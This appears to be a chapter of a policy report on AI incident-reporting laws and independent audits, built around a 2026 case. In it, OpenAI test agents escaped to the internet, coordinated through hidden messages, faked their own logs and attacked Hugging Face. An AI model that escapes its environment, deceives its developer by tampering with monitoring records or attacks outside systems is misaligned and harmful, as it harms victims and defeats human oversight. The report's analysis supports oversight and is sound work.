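Even among companies that published system cards before the law, disclosure varies widely. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. Length is a crude measure of disclosure, since a short report can include the most important results while a long one buries them. A better measure would count how many of a developer's main safety claims come with a method, a result and an estimate of how often the test misses a problem. Even this measure would not have revealed Anthropic's classifier gap, which the company itself overlooked for eleven months.

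## Reports of incidents and near misses

Frameworks and model reports mostly cover dangers that a developer has thought of in advance. Incident reports can cover the ones it missed, but only if somebody notices the event, decides that it meets a legal definition and reports it. Somebody must then investigate it and pass the lessons on to other developers.

Information can be lost at every step of reporting, and the losses multiply. In an invented example, AI systems cause 1,000 dangerous events in a year. Developers notice half of them, the legal definition covers a fifth of those, and developers report 80% of the events it covers. Officials investigate half of the reports and share the lessons from half of their investigations. Other developers then learn from 20 of the 1,000 events. A definition that covered twice as many events would double that number. The best-known case of 2026 got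 no further in California's reporting system because it fell outside the legal definition.

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho writes that the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded in its August 2026 investigation that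 they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

A developer can easily miss an incident if its agents tamper with the logs it would use to detect it. The victim may notice first but not know whose agents are responsible. In May, agents hijacked a German website, but Reuters did not publicly link them to OpenAI until early September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research organisation, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the AI firms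 themselves, and that mandatory reporting revealed none of them.

Older industries deal with scattered information by collecting reports from many kinds of people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In aviation, one main system and at least ten others collect reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, and a study estimated that 91% of collisions are reported. Few consumers report product problems directly to the government. In a European survey, 81% of those who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

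SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and presumably a hacked company could do so too. But Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports, is only required to review those from developers.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The California statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

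| Kind of incident | What must happen | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Someone accesses, changes or steals the weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but there was no reported harm on this scale |
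| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, with two further conditions | Arguable |

The words "causing death or bodily injury", a late addition, excluded the most obvious category. A California Legislature analysis says that amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm", and the commentary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* identifies these as loss of control and compromised weights. Without that change, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, because the loss of control would have been enough even without death or injury.

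The deception category is harder to rule out. Faking activity logs is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, but the deception must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exclusion for evaluations makes sense when a developer deliberately tests whether a model will deceive it, because the developer might otherwise have to file a report each time the model did. The exclusion applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was meant to bring out "this behavior", so it is narrower than Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer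 that agents in a hacking test are invited to get around security controls, and that altering logs is an ordinary part of hacking.

Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the breach must have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't define "materially". Hundreds of agents secretly coordinating a real attack seems like strong evidence of increased risk, but they attacked one company, apparently because of a test, and nobody has reported injuries. Snow's quoted remark doesn't show which of these phrases he thought decisive. The developer normally interprets them before the state has heard of the incident, and it has an obvious reason to interpret them narrowly.

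A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, since the state has little need for a frontier AI report about stolen passwords or fraudulent emails, which can affect any business. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack. SB 53 also failed to cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's, in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

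Governor Newsom's spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to revise that definition without waiting for the department's advice.

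### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York and Illinois laws would probably have led to the same result. The New York State Senate's text lists the same four kinds of incident and likewise requires death or bodily injury for a loss of control. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in the version that passed its first chamber. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the signed law as closely tracking the other two states' definitions. Neither law was in force in July, since both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, although Illinois delays its framework and audit duties until 2028.

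The EU's AI Act has a broader definition. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not require an incident to cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before it must be reported, and it has no exclusion for deception during tests. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve a signatory's model.

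GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. This doesn't prove that the law required the notice, since a company may report to be safe or to keep on good terms with a regulator. OpenAI could have argued that nobody suffered serious harm, or that an unreleased model under test falls outside the Act, whose duties mainly concern models on the European market. But the broader definition makes it riskier for a company not to report. The notice also gave European officials a formal report, while Californian officials had no right to one under SB 53.

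### How fast a developer must report

The deadlines vary more than the definitions do. The last column shows when a report would have been due if the breach had counted as a reportable incident and the reporting period had begun on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the usual report | Due date for the breach |
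|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours | Cal OES | 4 August |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours | Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | AI Office | 25 July |

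The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York requires this report only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. California has the same limit. If an agent escaped, hurt nobody and then threatened a hospital, the developer would first have to decide whether the escape fell into one of the four categories of critical safety incident.

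The start of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while under the Illinois bill it runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Illinois officials could therefore ask whether OpenAI had enough evidence on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, or even earlier. In California, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not discover the incident until 20 July.

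A report filed within three days will often be wrong about the cause. All three states let developers correct it later, and Wei and Heim suggest this combination of an early report and a later update for severe AI incidents because it alerts officials quickly and leaves time to investigate. Early warning is worth the errors if officials can use it to protect other victims, but if they would only file the report, an accurate account after 15 days is more useful. Under any deadline, the Hugging Face breach would have gone unreported if the definition of an incident did not cover it.

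### What near misses reveal

Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Hugging Face breach harmed Hugging Face, but for anyone worried about an attack on a hospital or a power grid, it was a near miss. The state definitions mostly leave out such events.

Near misses are useful mainly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

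Suppose AI causes one disaster every ten years and 30 near misses every year, and a new safeguard then halves both rates. The drop in near misses from 30 to about 15 would be convincing after one year, because so few would occur by chance only about once in 500 years. If officials counted only disasters, they would need over a century of data to reach the level of confidence scientists usually want.

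Near misses can reveal risks that a count of disasters leaves out. Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle's record of near misses was much more worrying than its record of disasters. Engineers had found that hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, and it was a failed seal that destroyed Challenger.

The argument depends on near misses having the same causes as disasters. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the site's rate of personal injuries had been improving, but fewer slips and falls did not mean that the equipment was safe. Similarly, a developer might report hundreds of cases of agents opening a forbidden file, and reduce that number every year, without learning much about whether a model could help make a pathogen. The 300-to-1 ratio may not apply to AI either. Near misses are most informative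 when they involve the same failure that a disaster would, such as agents escaping from their test environment and hiding the escape.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how often models do dangerous things, but also on how much people use them and how carefully the developer looks:

reports = runs × dangerous events per run × share noticed × share reported

Safety researchers call the number of runs the exposure. In aviation, exposure might be the number of flights, and in medicine, the number of patients who took a drug. The following example uses a hypothetical developer that reports everything it notices.

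| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 million |
| Dangerous events per million runs | 100 | 25 |
| Dangerous events | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share the developer notices | 10% | 40% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

The agents now cause a quarter as many dangerous events per run, and the total number of dangerous events has halved. But reports have doubled, because the developer now detects a larger share of the events. A newspaper that saw only the number of reports would conclude that things were getting worse, and a company that expected such coverage might decide not to improve its monitoring.

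The 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are hard to judge for the same reason. Eighty failures in a million tests would be a very different problem from 80 in a thousand. Readers also can't conclude from the number that OpenAI is more dangerous than a company that has admitted to three incidents. The other company may run fewer agents, monitor them less closely or use a stricter definition of losing control.

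A developer can estimate what share of incidents it detects by planting fake ones. If its monitors catch 40 of 100 planted incidents, and they catch real ones equally often, then a developer that has detected 200 real incidents has probably had about 500. Real incidents may be harder to catch, especially when AI agents are hiding them, so 500 is probably too low.

SB 53 requires developers to report almost none of this. Cal OES's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Developers don't have to say how many agents they run or how they noticed the problem. The office's annual totals will therefore be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean a safe year, but it could also mean that companies monitored poorly, ignored the law, or had many events that the definition excluded, like the Hugging Face breach.

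### What aviation did, and why railways could not copy it

Most proposals for AI near-miss reporting refer to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers report safety problems voluntarily. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard. It has received over two million reports since 1975, and these have revealed hazards that no other source did.

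The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine people who break its rules, so it gave the job of running ASRS to NASA, which can't. NASA removes the names from reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, the FAA waives fines for accidental violations that people report within ten days. This protects a pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude and reports it in time, but it doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

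The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system with the same rules, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI may be more like rail than aviation when it comes to incident reporting. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also note that the AI industry has almost no trade unions, whereas aviation unions help run some of the FAA's reporting programmes. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship in AI could let developers gain too much influence over their regulator.

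Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can remove a name and still publish a useful account. Only a handful of companies run frontier agents in large numbers, so a useful account of a breach might identify the company. A reporting system for individual engineers could work better, because a person can remain anonymous even when readers can guess the employer.

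As with ASRS, the agency that receives California's reports, Cal OES, cannot sue, and only the attorney general can. But SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other state agencies and does not promise developers that the state won't use them in court. Illinois sends the reports directly to its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Because that official might sue, a company's lawyers will read every sentence of a report before the company sends it.

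### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents like the Hugging Face breach, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. It recommends that governments:

1. make developers report near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
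4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties or liability
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons with other companies.

Several of these directly address the summer's events. Better tracing would have helped identify the agents that hijacked the German website. Rules on preserving data would help investigators, but agents that can fake their own logs might also fake the preserved copies. Developers would therefore need to store some records where agents can't change them. Keeping everything would be expensive and could endanger users' privacy.

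Independent investigation matters because a company has reasons to avoid asking who ignored a warning. OpenAI let in outside researchers after the breach, but voluntarily, and it limited what they could examine. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation either. American aviation has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Wei and Heim report that this arrangement makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because those that take part get access to information about the incident. An AI equivalent would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them already work for the companies it would investigate.

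### The risk of too many reports

Reporting every near miss could overwhelm the people who read the reports. If one company lost control of its agents 80 times, and near misses are far more common than losses of control, a few developers could send Cal OES thousands of reports a year. Staff might then spend so long on trivial events that they overlook important ones, and engineers might stop taking the forms seriously. Wei and Heim warn against setting the reporting threshold so low that this happens.

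A vague threshold causes different problems. When the American car safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problem the regulator had identified.

Precise exceptions can fail too. Many states exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key and could read the data. States that closed this loophole then had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53's requirement of bodily injury could create a similar loophole, because it lets a company leave out an event that almost any reader would consider serious.

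OpenAI has proposed a narrower change than GovAI's. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face and would probably produce few reports. But it would not cover the most informative kind of near miss, such as an agent that escaped its test environment and faked its logs but was caught before it reached anyone else.

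The best compromise may be to report different events at different speeds. A developer could report within 72 hours when an agent reaches an outside system without permission or deliberately hides what it is doing. It could report other incidents every quarter in a table, with the number of runs and the share of planted incidents its monitors caught. Officials could then calculate rates without reading a separate form for each incident. California already has a quarterly channel for summaries of internal risk, so the table would not require a new one.

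A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. CNA quotes the bill's sponsor calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Requiring reports when a system behaves dangerously is a better way to catch near misses than requiring them when someone is injured, though legislators would still have to decide how serious an attempt must be before companies have to report it.

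### What safe harbours give up

Suppose a developer has a near miss that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would bring $5 million in legal costs. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the incident will become public anyway and cost it $30 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $3 million, less than the cost of reporting, so the company doesn't report it.

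A safe harbour that reduced the cost of reporting to $1 million would change that decision, and so would better detection. If the chance of discovery rose to 20%, silence would have an expected cost of $6 million, and the company would report without any special protection. Whistleblowers and reliable tracing of agents can therefore achieve some of what safe harbours do without requiring the state to give up penalties.

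Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work well both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible. People tell investigators less when the same information can lead to a fine. But the threat of punishment can also make companies safer. A study they cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it discouraged unsafe practices. If a safe harbour removed all consequences, a developer could keep taking the same risk as long as it reported it each time.

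*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give them a financial reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing incident.

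How much a safe harbour reduces accountability depends on what it covers. The state could agree not to use a report as evidence but still sue if it could prove the same facts another way. It could also waive its own fines but let victims claim compensation, which would matter a great deal to a company like Hugging Face. AI rules could sensibly adopt exclusions like those in ASRS. A developer could then qualify for protection if its agent escaped without harming anyone and it reported the escape within days. It would not be protected for a break-in at another company or for a fifth escape through the same unrepaired flaw.

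### Sharing lessons without helping attackers

A detailed incident report may contain instructions for causing another incident. An account of how agents got out of OpenAI's test environment could help a criminal or another AI system use the same methods elsewhere. For reasons like this, California exempts incident reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider security risks before sharing the reports.

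That protects the information from attackers but doesn't get it to the people who could use it. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to warn other developers, and they won't be able to work out which flaw to fix from the anonymised annual totals. GovAI finds that the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry either.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The developers made it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The institute found it unclear how much companies use the agreement. It could spread warnings quickly, but officials can't rely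 on it because they may never see what is shared.

Delaying publication can solve part of the problem. If a particular piece of software let the agents out, officials could warn its maker and other developers privately, wait for a repair and then publish the account. Wei and Heim note that this works less well for failures in the models themselves, because developers can't remove a model's tendency to misbehave as easily as they can patch a security flaw. A description of that tendency might help attackers for a long time, but it may also be the most important thing for other developers to know, since their own models could have learned to behave the same way.

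## Independent audits

Frameworks, model reports and incident reports are mostly developers' accounts of themselves. In an independent audit, outsiders check such an account using information the public can't see. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California, New York and the EU mostly let developers decide whether to be audited.

What a reader can learn from an audit depends on what the auditor may examine, who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls the published report. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much these terms matter.

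### Compliance, claims and capabilities

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add filters if a model exceeds a threshold. The developer then releases a model with filters and says they block nearly all dangerous requests. Outsiders could check three things.

| Kind of check | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
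|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance | Did the developer run the tests and add the filters, as its framework promised? | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Audit of safety claims | Do the filters really block nearly all dangerous requests? | Dangers the developer made no claims about |
| Outside evaluation of a model | What can the model do when outsiders test it? | How the company behaves, and abilities the tests missed |

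A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit by keeping its weak promises. Such audits therefore give developers a reason to promise less, as does the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a compliance auditor can establish facts that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust, such as whether a test took place before or after release.

METR has also done other kinds of checks. In June 2026 it published a summary of the tests it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. A month earlier, it had reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated AI research in the company's February Risk Report.

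*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal with more than 40 contributors, would have auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. An auditor could then report that a company had kept every promise but that the promises were inadequate. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and these organisations could gain from a larger market for audits.

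### Scope: the investigation at OpenAI

An auditor and a company first have to agree on what the audit will cover. At the end of July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, began investigating the breach at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI:

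1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

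Mission Local reported that OpenAI "limited investigators to 18 days". That figure refers to the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, not how long they worked. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Almost all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied about one week of activity.

Mission Local also reported that the investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and METR's report confirms this. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far security was compromised, how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training.

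The dates alone would have ruled out a judgement on OpenAI's response, because the investigators' period ended six days before the company detected suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company detected the activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July.

| Question a reader might have | Could the investigation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the agents coordinate the attack? | Yes |
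| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Mostly, from their recorded reasoning |
| Did OpenAI ignore warning signs in May? | No, they came before the agreed period |
| Would OpenAI's normal cyber filters have stopped the attack? | No, though the investigators thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions |
| Did OpenAI respond well and fix the problem? | No |

Three people with six days could not have answered everything, and answering seven questions carefully is more useful than rushing through thirty. The narrow scope becomes a problem when people treat the report as a verdict on the company. The report contains strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but little about whether OpenAI can safely be trusted with the next model.

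A wider audit would have to include the company itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which covers who can approve or stop a release. They expect findings about governance to last longest and findings about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. The paper is about internal auditors, who report to a company's board. These auditors may see more than outsiders do, but they have a weaker claim to independence.

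### Access: how much an auditor needs to see

Once the scope is settled, the auditor needs access to the model. This ranges from "black-box" access, which lets the auditor send the model questions and read its answers, to "white-box" access, which also includes the model's internal calculations.

The investigators at OpenAI had unusual access to records. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they couldn't query the internal model behind roughly 95% of the activity, so they couldn't rerun the events under different conditions to see what had caused the behaviour. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

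Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, but auditors want it because some problems aren't visible from outside. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team that could study a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not.

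In a study dated 25 November, Goyal and colleagues examined whether an auditor can make up for poor access with more data or more computing power. They simulated audits with "probes", small neural networks that they trained to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model a probe could access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, and recorded the best result for each combination. If two combinations worked equally well, an auditor could exchange one resource for the other.

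| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting manipulation | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to find | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer had substituted the model's response to a different input | Whether a model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
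| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More data and computing power | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers | The first internal layer the auditor could see |

Measuring unfairness precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose an auditor sends a lending model n applications, half from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. If the model approves about half of each group, the typical error in the measured gap is about 1 ÷ √n. With 100 applications that is 10 percentage points, and getting it down to one point takes 10,000. The auditor's main problem is a small sample, which sending more applications fixes.

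More queries help less against a developer that substitutes answers, because the extra answers may also be false. An auditor with access to the model's internals can check whether an answer fits the computation that supposedly produced it. In the lie-detection task, access to one internal layer made the crucial difference, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

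The study supports letting a company that won't reveal a model's internals offer more queries instead. That would be a fair exchange for some audits, but a bad one if the auditor suspected manipulation. However, none of the three tasks measured a catastrophic risk, and two used tiny models built for the purpose. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, unlike a real auditor. The study's "exchange rates" therefore shouldn't be copied into law, but they are a reason to run similar studies on dangerous capabilities.

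The investigators at OpenAI also needed a lot of computing power to cover the material in the time they had. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

### From evidence to judgement

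An auditor who receives documents from a company needs to know what the company left out. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set for the third visit, built from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

To test whether the set was complete, the investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each one was written. From this they estimated that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor can use this method by starting from a record the company didn't select and checking whether the selected records account for it.

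In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of some of their own commands, a problem few financial auditors have to consider. The investigators saw only small, obvious fakes, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing agents too charitably, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

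The auditor must then judge whether the evidence shows compliance. Suppose a developer promised to finish its safety tests before each of 20 releases and was late once. An auditor might call that a 95% success rate and report substantial compliance. But if the late test was for the most capable model, that failure may matter more than the 19 successes. AI auditors don't yet have rules like those accountants have developed over decades for deciding which errors are serious enough to report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, and to let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

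An auditor's judgement can also become outdated, because a company may change its model or its filters the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### Who decides what gets published

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

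The dispute concerns "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company and see far more than ordinary testers. The companies fear that they could carry secrets to a rival, which is a serious concern when a training method may be worth billions of dollars. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

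Both companies dispute parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides build a working relationship. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text, but that it removes confidential information and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters' sources described strict demands from both companies in the talks as late as 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators.

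Evaluators argue that a company can use secrecy to hide risk. A fact about how a developer trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model is dangerous. Under a contract that Reuters saw, the company can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that companies control the access evaluators depend on, so evaluators know that criticizing a company may harm them. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

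The investigation at OpenAI shows how redaction can work fairly well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. But the published report marks its redactions, so readers know where information is missing, and it opens with the investigators' statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

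The investigators said they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. This worry affected how they drafted and redacted the report, they said, although they stand by their conclusions. A contract clause would not remove this pressure as long as every investigation depends on an invitation.

A company can protect its legitimate interests with a right to redact secrets from the audit report, as long as each important redaction is marked. A right to approve the whole report would also let the company suppress conclusions that contain no secrets. If the company and the auditor disagree about a redaction, a regulator who has seen the full text could decide. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 lists independent evaluation among its measures, but Reuters notes that it does not say how companies should conduct it.

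### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor verifies more of the company's information instead of taking it on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude from a good result | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Looks mainly at a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The system probably has the properties described, if that information is accurate | Yes, this is the best current practice |
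| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The main claims survived a broader check, but the company may have hidden something important | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines systems and practices more fully | Serious problems would probably have come to light, though major deception remains possible | No |
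| AAL-4 | Verifies enough to rule out major deception | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything that matters | No |

The last row of the table may be the most important, because no auditor can currently tell the public that a frontier developer isn't deceiving it in some significant way. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They also want research into the tools that the higher levels would need.

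An audit's level describes how much confidence the audit deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find a serious fault at one company while an AAL-1 audit misses the same fault at another and produces a glowing report. Readers also still need to check what an audit covered, whatever its level. The investigators at OpenAI checked some of their data carefully, but even more careful checks of the agents' behaviour would not have told readers about the safeguards.

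### What Illinois will require

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the state's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. From 1 January 2028, frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. A company that meets these criteria later has 90 days to comply.

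The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated
- its internal controls and governance
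- the auditor's methods
- any conflicts of interest.

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the National Law Review. A developer that fails to get an audit faces the same fines as for other violations of the law.

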